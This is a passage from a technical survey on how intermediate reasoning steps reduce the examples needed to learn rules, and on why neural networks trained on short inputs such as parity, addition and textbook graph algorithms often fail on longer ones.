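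With a million rules and a CoT information of 0.5, showing the intermediate steps reduces the number of examples needed from about 1,690 to 34. A value of 0.5 means that every rule with an answer error above 1% gets its steps or its answer wrong on at least 39% of inputs, since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61.

The CoT information is never below ε, because a rule that gives a wrong answer has already failed to match. How far it exceeds ε depends on what the steps contain:

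- If the steps have nothing to do with the answer, a learner gains nothing from them.
- If each record consists of the rule's answers to T independent inputs, one record is worth T pairs.
- If each record states the whole rule, the CoT information is infinite and one example is enough.

There is also a lower bound on the number of examples needed. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability that some rule with an error of at least ε fits the whole sample is at least δ. In the worked example, five records are too few, which leaves a considerable gap between 5 and 34.

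Records are often expensive to produce, and Altabaa and colleagues also analyze data sets that mix them with plain pairs. If there are γ pairs for every record, the denominator becomes γε + I(ε). With 100 pairs per record, the example needs 12 records and 1,200 pairs instead of 34 records.

These results assume that some rule in the class reproduces the recorded steps exactly. Otherwise, showing the steps can make learning worse. If some rules in the class get every answer right but none can produce the recorded steps, minimising errors on the full records does not favour the rules with the right answers. The learner would do better to ignore the steps.

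### Two simulations

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty tested the theory on two classes of rules, each small enough for a computer to list in full. In each test the learner picked at random among the rules that fitted its sample.

The first class consisted of finite automata, and the record was the sequence of states visited. The researchers drew a target automaton at random and trained on uniformly random strings, repeating this 500 times for each sample size. For strings of length 10, the theory predicted that showing the states would reduce the number of examples needed for zero error by a factor of about 600. The measured reduction was by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. This factor should grow with string length, probably because a longer string passes through more of the automaton's transition table. Revealing only the first few states of each record gave most of the benefit.

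The second class consisted of iterated linear thresholds. A rule takes the last eight bits of the text, multiplies each by a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and writes a 1 if the sum is at least 0 and a 0 otherwise. It does this 16 times, and the last bit is the answer. The theory predicted that the intermediate steps would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 6, and the measured factor was about 5. The gain was smaller partly because every rule that ever gave a wrong answer did so on at least about 5% of inputs, so input-output pairs alone ruled out wrong rules fairly quickly.

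The close match supports CoT information as a measure of how much records of the intermediate steps help. The two results also show that the gain varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, so seeing the steps does not guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the number of examples needed.

### Does a longer computation need more examples?

Joshi and colleagues study rules that write one symbol at a time. At each of T steps, the rule reads the input and the symbols it has written so far, then writes the next symbol. The last symbol is the answer. Language models generate text in the same way, using the same weights at every step.

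If the class is finite, the bound does not depend on T. Applying each of a million rules T times gives at most a million functions from input to answer, so the first formula still holds. For infinite classes, T can matter a great deal. Below, d is the VC dimension of the class of single-step rules, with 0 and 1 as the only symbols.

With the steps shown, m examples reveal all mT texts on which the rule had to choose its next symbol. The rules can produce at most about (emT/d)ᵈ patterns on these texts, and the logarithm of that number grows only like d ln T. With answers alone, the learner does not know which texts the rule passed through. Each input has up to 2ᵀ possible continuations, so the number of texts to consider rises from mT to about m·2ᵀ, and the logarithm grows like dT. Joshi and colleagues prove that for some classes the number of examples needed must grow linearly with T. For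 any learner given fewer than dT/2 pairs, some target in the class makes it wrong on at least a quarter of inputs with probability at least 0.8.

A simple class of rules from Hanneke and colleagues shows how this can happen. Each rule has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The VC dimension for a single step is 1. When the inputs are 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to a string of T zeros, a rule whose sequence begins with T zeros gives bits T + 1 to 2T of that sequence as its answers after T steps. These bits can be anything. An input-output pair reveals one of them, while a record of the intermediate steps for the longest input reveals all T.

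Hanneke and colleagues obtain slower growth by restricting where the 1s may appear in the sequences. For essentially any rate between constant and linear, such as the square root of T, they construct a class whose sample complexity from answers alone grows at that rate. They also prove that no dimension like the VC dimension can both identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound that growth.

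With the steps shown, they remove the dependence on T, but their bound includes a factor that can be exponential in d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes that factor too, showing that learning to reproduce a whole record takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning a single step. Li's learner is impractical, though, because for each new input it has to build a graph of all the records that the class could produce.

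*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the same rate for two-symbol alphabets with a much simpler method. The method trains several rules on random resamples of the data and chooses each symbol by majority vote. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, 16 rules are enough. A single consistent rule can need more examples by a factor of log T, because one wrong symbol anywhere makes the whole record wrong. Voting helps because different rules tend to go wrong at different steps. The constant factor in the proof exceeds 80,000, so the theorem describes how the requirement scales but does not give a usable number of examples.

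The benefit also depends on reusing one rule at every step. Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) analysed training with visible steps but allowed a different function at each step. Its bounds on the number of examples grow linearly with the number of steps, T, and Joshi and colleagues note that this growth is unavoidable when the steps do not share a rule.

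### The cost of finding the rule

Sample complexity doesn't include the computation needed to find a rule that fits the examples. The intermediate steps may matter even more for this computation than for the number of examples. A record of T steps splits into T examples of what to write next, so if single-step rules are easy to learn, learning from records is easy too. With only the answers, the learner also has to work out the intermediate steps.

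Joshi and colleagues prove that linear thresholds with real-valued weights can be learned in polynomial time when the intermediate steps are shown. Each recorded bit gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming solves these inequalities efficiently. From answers alone, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class if inverting RSA, a widely used cipher, is hard. With unlimited computing time, the two settings differ much less. If the rule reads the last d bits, the known bounds on the number of examples are of order d² from answers alone and d with the steps shown, even for very long computations. Joshi and colleagues do not know whether such a gap really exists.

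The bounds also assume a learner that returns a rule consistent with the examples, which gradient descent does not always do. Even when it does, counting weight settings gives very weak guarantees. Zaremba and Sutskever's addition network has 2.5 million weights. At 32 bits each, they have up to 2 to the power of 80 million settings, and the first formula then requires more than five billion examples for 1% error. If a network learns from far fewer, the reason must be the task, the distribution or the network's inductive bias, none of which is included in that count.

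### Longer test inputs

Most of these results also assume that test inputs come from the training distribution. The 2026 theorem on majority votes further requires training and test records to have the same number of steps. Altabaa and colleagues (2025) allow the test distribution to differ. They define a version of CoT information that measures how easily records from the training distribution expose rules that fail on the test distribution, and their bound keeps the same form.

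For finite automata, training on the intermediate states can guarantee length generalisation. Suppose all training strings have length 2 and the candidates are the two parity rules from before. Both automata start in state A and answer yes in state B. Input-output pairs of this length never distinguish them, but a single example that includes the states does. If the first symbol is 1, the automaton for 1s moves to B while the automaton for 0s stays in A, and if it is 0, the reverse happens.

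There are 16 possible transition tables for two states and two symbols. If a table has a wrong entry, a random string of length 2 uses that entry, and so reveals the error, with probability at least 1/4. A wrong table therefore matches m random records with probability at most (3/4)ᵐ, and 21 records are enough to identify the correct table with 95% confidence. The learner's automaton is then right on strings of every length, even though it trained on strings of at most two symbols. Altabaa and colleagues prove the general version for automata in which every state can be reached by a short string.

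The guarantee depends on the hypothesis class H. If H also contains rules that follow the parity automaton for two symbols and then do something else, those rules match every record of a string of length 2. No number of such records can rule them out, just as the pairs did not rule out the wrong parity rule.

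## What happens when networks trained on answers alone meet larger inputs?

There is little theory to predict which of the many functions that fit a set of short strings gradient descent will find, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers train a network on small inputs, giving it only the final answers, and then test it on larger ones. Accuracy usually falls, often to the level of guessing, but a few networks keep working far beyond their training range.

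### Strings longer than any in training

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind compared a broad range of network designs in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). They trained 20,910 networks on 15 string tasks, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. A network's score is the share of answer symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. Results vary with the seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the starting weights, so the researchers report the best of ten seeds.

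The researchers ranked the tasks by the kind of memory an ideal machine would need. Regular tasks such as parity need only a fixed amount of memory. Others need a stack, a pile of symbols where only the top one is accessible, and the hardest need a tape that the machine can move along and rewrite. Besides standard networks, the researchers tested recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. Here are five of the 15 tasks. Guessing scores 50%, except on bucket sort, where it scores 20%.

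| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Bucket sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Delétang and colleagues counted 90% accuracy as success. By that standard, the plain recurrent network succeeded only on the four regular tasks, while the stack network succeeded on seven tasks and the tape network on 11. The transformer succeeded on two, bucket sort and a task that only requires comparing the first symbol with the last. No network succeeded on multiplication or square roots.

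Training drew fresh strings throughout, and the networks were large enough to fit the training lengths perfectly, so neither a lack of data nor a lack of capacity can explain the failures. A low score shows that this training procedure did not find weights that solve the task, but such weights may still exist. Even some of the networks counted as successful got slightly worse as strings grew, and the tests stopped at 500 symbols.

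More recent work makes the transformer's position on parity look worse. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, ran over 200,000 training runs on sums of numbers modulo m, where m = 2 is parity. For each design they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, judged on new strings of the same range of lengths. These are the sizes for parity with answers alone, when training strings have lengths from 2 up to a maximum:

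| Design | Maximum 5 | Maximum 10 | Maximum 20 | Maximum 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Recurrent, one matrix per symbol | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

The transformer failed on 20-bit strings even when its training set contained 20-bit strings. With m = 10 or more, it did not learn the task even for strings of up to five numbers, while the LSTM learned the task with m = 10 for strings of up to ten numbers from 8,600 examples.

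When the researchers also supplied the strings in order of length, shortest first, the LSTM learned parity for lengths up to 30 from 16 strings. Sixteen strings taken in that order have at most four bits each, so the network was right on strings more than seven times as long as any it had trained on. Sixteen examples is not far from the seven pairs that are enough, in theory, for a learner that prefers automata with few states. The transformer needed 913 strings to learn lengths up to 10 and did not learn lengths up to 20.

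Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how much of what a network learns at one length carries over to others. For sums modulo 5, they compared the number of examples one network needs to learn all lengths up to 10 with the total that separate networks need to learn one length each. Both recurrent designs needed far fewer examples to learn all the lengths together. The transformer needed about as many as the separate networks combined, or more, which suggests that it learns a different solution for each length. The combinations of design and training format that shared the most between lengths were also the ones that worked on longer strings.

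### A hundred times the training length, on random numbers

Every design in the 2022 comparison failed at multiplication, but an earlier network had already learned it. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, then updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights at each step. The number of steps equals the length of the input, so computation grows roughly with the square of the length, which is enough for long multiplication. The network has only about 30,000 weights.

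A Neural GPU trained on some 200,000 random examples, with binary numbers of up to 20 bits, made no errors in tests of addition and multiplication on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An LSTM with attention got 73% of additions right at 25 bits and none at 100. A recurrent network with a stack got 88% right at 100 bits and none at 200. Some Neural GPUs that learned addition from only 2,000 examples still worked at 200 bits.

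Each result, however, came from a search over 729 training runs with different settings and seeds. Many of the networks worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few made no errors at 2,000.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, then found that even the best networks had not learned addition. The networks got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in training, but failed when a carry had to pass through many digits. In 999999 + 1, for example, a carry passes through every digit. Random numbers rarely produce long carries, because the chance that a carry continues for k places falls as 2⁻ᵏ in binary and 10⁻ᵏ in decimal. Fewer than one in 500 random 2,000-bit sums contains a carry of 20 places. A network that fails on every long carry can therefore make no errors in a test on random numbers.

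The researchers trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded how long a carry had to be before the network was wrong half the time. For 94% of the seeds, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. A random 100-digit sum has less than one chance in a million of containing a nine-digit carry. Adding long carries to the training data, which used 20-digit numbers, raised the limit, but the resulting networks usually handled carries of only 20 digits, not 30.

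One network trained on multiplication could multiply 2 by 2 but got the answer wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded in this way. These errors differed between random seeds, so averaging several networks could remove them, but all the networks failed on long carries.

The Neural GPU results are a decade old but still clearly show the difference between expected and worst-case loss. At 100 digits, the network's expected loss on random inputs was under 1%, while its worst-case loss was 100%. Tests of long arithmetic therefore need deliberately chosen inputs as well as chosen lengths.

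### Transformers and long addition

Transformers needed a good deal of help to add numbers longer than those they were trained on. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports that four earlier studies had succeeded on test numbers 1.0 to 1.5 times as long as the training numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained on 30 million sums of numbers up to 40 digits long and reached more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit numbers, which are 2.5 times as long.

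The researchers changed both the text and the design of the network. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so that each new digit of the answer depends only on two input digits and one carry. They also put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Without the letters, the networks failed at longer lengths, and some failed even at 40 digits. The researchers also changed the position encoding, the numbers that tell a transformer where each symbol is, and in training drew positions from a wider range than the test would need. The text doesn't include the carries, so this is still training on answers, but the format already shows which digits to add, which is part of the problem.

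The 98% figure is the best of ten runs that differed only in their starting weights. All ten had nearly zero training loss and were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, so neither result would have identified the good run. Accuracy on longer sums varied greatly between runs, and two scored close to zero in the analysis of 100-digit errors. Changing the order of the training data while keeping the starting weights also made a large difference. During training, accuracy on long sums rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next.

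Zhou and colleagues found about as many mistakes in sums with carries as in sums without. In an earlier test, networks trained on 10 digits and tested on 11 often summed digits next to the correct ones. So the transformer's main difficulty seems to be finding the right digits, whereas the Neural GPU's was moving the carry. The comparison is not quite fair, because an ordinary carry of one or two places is much easier than the long ones that Price and colleagues constructed.

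*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports results for transformers trained on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on that task failed on longer sums. When they also trained on related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as adding without carrying and marking where carries occur, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Copying the first number, an unrelated task with equally long inputs, did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing longer inputs. Even with the related tasks, results varied noticeably across the five seeds, as in earlier studies, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits swung up and down during training.

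The accuracy of recurrent networks on longer inputs also varies between seeds. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a recurrent network with a short attention window to add numbers modulo 5, using sequences of up to 40 numbers and seven seeds. They gave the network the correct running total at every position, which is more help than the final answer alone. Average accuracy was 98.8% at length 40 and 69% at length 80, where individual seeds ranged from 33% to 87%. At length 320 it was 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A longer attention window in the top layer cut the standard deviation across seeds at length 80 from 22 points to 6, but raised average accuracy only to 75%. Reporting only the best seed, as in the 2022 comparison, would have given 87% for the original network.

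The best seed shows what a design can learn, but anyone who has to train one network and use it needs to know the average and the spread across seeds, which are much less encouraging.

### Thirty textbook algorithms

Tasks on strings and sums cover only a narrow range of algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) assembled 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including ones for sorting, searching, shortest paths, string matching and convex hulls. CLRS-30, as the benchmark is called, represents every problem as a graph. In sorting, for example, each number is a node, and the network has to point from each number to the one before it in sorted order.

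Training inputs have 16 nodes and test inputs have 64. The original training set has 1,000 examples per algorithm, and the score is roughly the share of individual outputs, such as pointers, that are correct. In the 2022 tests, a message-passing network scored over 90% at 16 nodes on nearly all of eight representative algorithms. At 64 nodes, it averaged 45% across all 30 algorithms, scoring 12% on sorting and 3% on string matching. The best of the five designs averaged 51%.

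Those networks trained with hints, the recorded states of the algorithm at each step. Veličković and colleagues considered hints essential, partly because the algorithm "may not be statistically identifiable from a small set of input/output pairs", though they did not prove this. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments to check it. Removing the hints raised the message-passing network's average from 51% to 60% and improved its results on 22 of the 30 algorithms.

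Mahdavi and colleagues therefore trained on answers alone, with 100,000 examples per task instead of 1,000. A hybrid of two network designs averaged 74%. Much of their paper explains why accuracy at 16 nodes is such a poor predictor of accuracy at 64.

Accuracy at 16 nodes is a poor guide to accuracy at 64, partly because nearly every network is almost perfect at 16 nodes. On one task, finding the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, all the networks scored 99.5% at 16 nodes, but some scored about 60% at 64 nodes and others about 80%. On another task, accuracy at 64 nodes rose from around 30% to over 90% after accuracy at 16 nodes had stopped improving. Stopping training when accuracy at 16 nodes levelled off would have produced a much worse network.

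Node labels also change with graph size. The benchmark labels node i of n with the number (i − 1)/n, so in a 16-node graph the labels run from 0 to nearly 1 in steps of 1/16. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network with perfect accuracy on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path to its end before turning back, and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph with their labels unchanged. The graph was no larger than those in training, but its labels ran only from 0 to just under 0.25, and the network failed. Training with randomly spaced labels raised the average score over seven tasks that depend on node order from 60% to 66%.

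Training data can also be too uniform to identify the algorithm. On a tree, breadth-first search, which visits all the nearest nodes before moving further out, gives the same output as depth-first search because every node points to its parent. Training on any number of trees therefore cannot show which of the two produced the answers. The benchmark's random graphs are not all trees, but those of the same size are much alike, so a modest sample may contain few cases that distinguish one rule from another.

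The same uniformity can make a test too easy. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of a graph in two. The hybrid network scored 98.69% on finding bridges at 64 nodes, but almost all the bridges in the test graphs lay on chains of nodes hanging off one large cluster. Mahdavi and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two clusters. In one graph of each pair, the clusters were joined by a single edge, which was therefore a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joined the clusters, so the first edge was not a bridge. The network got only seven pairs right (0.7%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something other than what makes an edge a bridge.

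Scoring outputs one by one also hides how often a network gets part of an answer wrong. A separate experiment doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and the number of neighbours per node from 4 to 8. On shortest paths from a single source, the network got 99.5% of individual outputs right and 85% of whole graphs, about the rate that independent errors at 32 nodes would produce. On shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, it got 64% of outputs right and no whole graphs.

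The researchers then changed one property of the inputs at a time. On depth-first search, accuracy was 82% when only the number of nodes doubled and 99% when only the number of neighbours did. On all-pairs shortest paths, accuracy fell to 65% with more nodes and to 52% with more neighbours. So "larger inputs" can combine several changes, and a network may tolerate one but not another.

### Near-perfect averages in 2026

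The best networks no longer score as low as they did in 2022. *FloydNet*, released in January 2026, keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it by way of a third node. According to *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), its published CLRS-30 average is 96.64%, but ten of the 30 scores come from runs with hints, and the average without hints is about 94.8%. *FloydNet* (2026) also extends the tests to graphs of 256 nodes. Scores still depend heavily on the method. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports 88.41% for a different approach.

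Mohsenvand's own network, which has the same pairwise design, trains on answers alone. It averages 97.04% over three seeds when a separate network learns each task, and 97.20% when a single network learns all 30. The strong results of 2026 therefore do not depend on hints, though they do depend on an architecture that suits the tasks. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), networks with discrete internal states score perfectly on several graph algorithms. These networks learn their states from hints, and Mohsenvand notes that without hints such a network labels only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search at 64 nodes.

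The 97% average at 64 nodes was measured at only four times the training size, a limit that *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) had already noted when it proposed a benchmark with larger graphs. Mohsenvand tested saved networks for single-source shortest paths on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of which was 63 roads from the start. In the training graphs, no town could be more than 15 roads away. The version behind the 97.04% average had to name the previous town on the shortest route to each town. Its three seeds got 58, 27 and 137 towns right. Every mistake was on a town at least 27 roads from the start, and two of the three seeds were wrong on all 168 towns that were 40 or more roads away.

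The seeds also differ on the standard test. On depth-first search at 64 nodes, three seeds of the same version scored 96.6%, 76.0% and 87.6%.

A second version of the network passes only the results of comparisons from one step to the next, instead of real numbers, in which small errors can build up. It got every town right on the 250-town map with all three seeds, but a fixed rule written by Mohsenvand added up the route lengths, so the network had less to learn. On depth-first search, which needs no such arithmetic, it was right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

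Mohsenvand's most impressive result is on a simpler task, picking the item with the highest priority from a set. Training sets had at most 16 items. Networks trained from ten random seeds were tested on sets of up to 16,384 items, about a thousand times larger, and none fell below 99.95% accuracy at any size. The best previously published method scored 62.7% at 4,096 items. A version that made the same comparisons but counted their results approximately during training fell to 42% at that size. The test sets were random, so they could have missed rare failures of the kind Price and colleagues found, but high accuracy no longer depends on the choice of seed.

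Some tasks remain hard because small training graphs seldom contain the cases that matter. On one such task, finding which nodes of a directed graph can reach each other, the average score was 90.0%. Mohsenvand then trained several networks, changed small graphs one edge at a time, and added the graphs on which the networks disagreed to the training data. The average rose to 97.1%. The added graphs were no larger than the old ones, so the gain came entirely from better examples.

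### Language models that write out their working

All the networks so far started from random weights and learned a few tasks at most. A large language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, including arithmetic and computer programs. It can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which allows more computation on longer problems. These differences make a small transformer's failure on 20-bit parity poor evidence about what a large language model can do. They also make it hard to conclude from a language model's success on a long sum that training on answers alone teaches addition.

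To isolate the effect of pretraining, Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. They trained each one further on reversed addition and on finding paths through mazes. The original model had almost no success at reversed addition, and the symbols in the maze task were new to it. Versions with more pretraining did better on inputs longer than those in the extra training. The model had learned something reusable from general text, though the experiment does not show what.

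Training a network to write out the steps can make a task learnable, but it does not guarantee that the solution extends to longer inputs. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their small transformer to write every running total after reading the string, it learned parity for lengths up to 20 from 744 examples, a task it never learned from answers alone. It still did not reuse what it learned at one length for other lengths. For sums modulo 5, a single network for all lengths needed more than three times as many examples as separate networks for each length needed in total.

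Much of the direct testing of language models on textbook algorithms is older. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turned the 30 CLRS algorithms into text and trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to write out their execution on problems of chosen sizes. It then tested the model on problems of up to 64 items. The training data contained the steps as well as the answers, so this model belongs with the networks trained on hints.

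The closest 2026 evidence comes from Mohsenvand, who gave an open model with 7 billion weights a list of statements, such as who is whose mother, and asked whether one person was another's ancestor, which requires chaining the statements together. With 1,000 statements, the model's accuracy was 44%. A small pairwise network attached to the same model and trained on lists of at most 16 statements answered every question about 1,000-statement lists correctly for all six seeds. Because the attached network relied on the language model's reading of each statement, the language model could read the statements individually but could not reliably combine them on its own.

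On CLUTRR, a set of short family stories in which the reader must work out how two people are related, the same open model got 33.3% right. Stronger models do better. Mohsenvand cites 56.3% for Llama-3-70B, between 57.6% and 61.9% for GPT-4o, and 73.2% for the best reasoning model. However, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o date from 2024, and the stories test both reading informal English and chaining relations, so an error could come from either.

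None of these figures measures the strongest models of late 2026 on long multiplication without a calculator or a program to run. A good test would include long carries and padded numbers, and would compare direct answers with answers worked out step by step. The older failures are well supported for small transformers trained on answers alone, but without such a test we don't know whether they apply to the largest models.

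## Why does a network that fits its examples fail on larger inputs?

A network can be right on every training example and wrong on larger inputs for three different reasons.

- **Representation.** No setting of the network's weights computes the right function at every size.
- **Selection.** Some setting does, but training prefers another consistent hypothesis.
- **Search.** The data determine the right function, but gradient descent does not reach it in any reasonable time.

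A proof of impossibility or a hand-built set of weights settles whether the network can represent the algorithm. If it can, a training loss near zero with errors on larger inputs usually means a selection failure, in which training finds a wrong rule that fits the examples. A loss that never falls means a search failure, in which training finds no rule that fits. Adding examples that contradict the wrong rule should fix a selection failure but does little for a search failure. Another test is to start training from weights that already solve the task. If the network drifts away from them, training leads to a different solution even when it starts at a correct one. Transformers learning parity have problems with representation, selection, and search.

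### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Most feedforward layers use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A network with one hidden layer of such units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\ w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

Suppose the input moves outward from the origin in a direction v, so that x = tv with t growing. Unit j then contributes a_j max(0, t(w_j·v) + b_j), which has at most one kink, at t = −b_j/(w_j·v). Beyond the last kink, every unit is either off for good or on for good, so

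$$f(tv) = \beta t + c, \qquad \beta = \sum_{j:\ w_j\cdot v>0} a_j\,(w_j\cdot v).$$

No setting of the weights can therefore match a curve such as x² for all x. A network that fits x² perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues in a straight line with its slope at x = 1, outputs 19 at x = 10 instead of 100.

The formula shows only that the output eventually becomes a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens soon after the training data end. They proved it for extremely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. The slope of such a network comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). The networks extrapolated quadratic functions, cosines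 and square roots badly, but they extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When the data kept one input constant, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, the errors were much larger.

This explains why some graph networks handle larger graphs and others don't. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeating the update

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,],$$

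where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v,u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If a graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, its learned layers only have to add two numbers, which is a linear task. If it combines messages by summing them, the learned layers have to produce the minimum themselves, and they can imitate it only within the range of the training data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the choice mattered little on familiar inputs but a great deal on larger graphs and unseen edge lengths. The researchers also proved that networks that sum cannot extrapolate the task of finding the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph.

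A network with the maximum built in can represent that task, but it still needs suitable training data. It did worse when trained only on cycles, or only on graphs in which every node has four neighbours, because the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours never varied. For shortest paths, errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. These are selection failures, since the same network succeeds when trained on more varied graphs.

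### Layers, counts and positions

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, while an automaton reading a string takes one step per symbol. A transformer can get by with fewer layers than steps by combining steps. In parity, for example, the symbol 1 swaps the states "even" and "odd" and the symbol 0 leaves them alone, so each symbol is a function on states. The network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can run every finite automaton this way. The number of layers needed still grows with the logarithm of the length, so ten rounds of pairing are enough for 1,024 symbols, but 2,048 symbols need eleven.

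A single transformer layer can compute parity. Attention adds up the bits, and the feedforward part determines whether the total is odd. The layer's width limits how large a total it can handle. The right answer alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises, so the output has to change direction at nearly every count, and each ReLU unit allows only one such change. A layer with 1,000 units therefore cannot handle counts much above 1,000. Liu and colleagues' construction also needs a number of units proportional to the input length, unless the units use a periodic function such as a sine.

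Some automata are harder, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as someone shuffles them. Liu and colleagues prove that no constant number of layers of reasonable width can do this at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that theorists believe to be different, are the same.

Positions cause a separate problem. Many transformers learn one vector for each position, so if no training string reaches position 51, the vector for that position stays untrained. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) argues that fixed encodings in general tie what the network learns to the training length. Liu and colleagues trained all the vectors by placing short strings at random offsets in a long window. Accuracy on longer strings improved but did not become perfect, and removing position encodings gave similar results, so untrained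 positions are only part of the explanation.

Depth also seems to play a part. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat the same layers more times on longer problems. These transformers generalised to longer inputs better than the baseline methods.

### Which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs

We cannot tell from these limits which tasks a given transformer will extend to longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for predicting this, based on a programming language called RASP. RASP has no loops, and each line of a program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The paper's restricted version, RASP-L, uses only small whole numbers. A RASP-L program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not do arithmetic such as halving a position,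 because no natural position encoding supports that at every length.

Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program describes that solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and fails on longer inputs.

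The first two conditions concern representation and the third concerns selection. Under the conjecture, transformers in effect have an inductive bias toward the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs, but with a language that matches the network.

The researchers tested seven tasks, four with a short program and three for which they could not write one.

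| Task | Short program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from a to b | yes | trained up to length 60, nearly perfect at 150 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | yes | trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | yes | trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| Most frequent symbol | yes | trained up to 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copying, symbols repeated | no | failed |
| Addition | no | no better than guessing at 5 or more symbols beyond training |
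| Parity | no | no better than guessing at 5 or more symbols beyond training |

The two copying tasks differ only in the strings the network has to copy. If no symbol repeats, the network can find the current symbol in the input and write the one that follows it. If the string contains only two different symbols, this look-up is ambiguous, so the network has to keep track of exact positions.

A network can also fail on larger inputs because of the examples chosen to train it. Networks that learned to count from sequences of a single length could not count longer ones at all. Networks learning addition in the usual digit order, with markers for each place, failed on carries longer than those in training. They succeeded when the training examples covered carry lengths evenly, which made long carries common. More examples of the same kind often do not help. In one case Yang and colleagues describe,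 training on 30 digits worked at 60, but adding data beyond a certain amount made little difference. For a fixed total of training text, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* finds that using longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than using more of them.

The conjecture predicts how the trained network behaves, not that its weights resemble the program. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until one of them starts to help.

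### A theorem about an idealised learner

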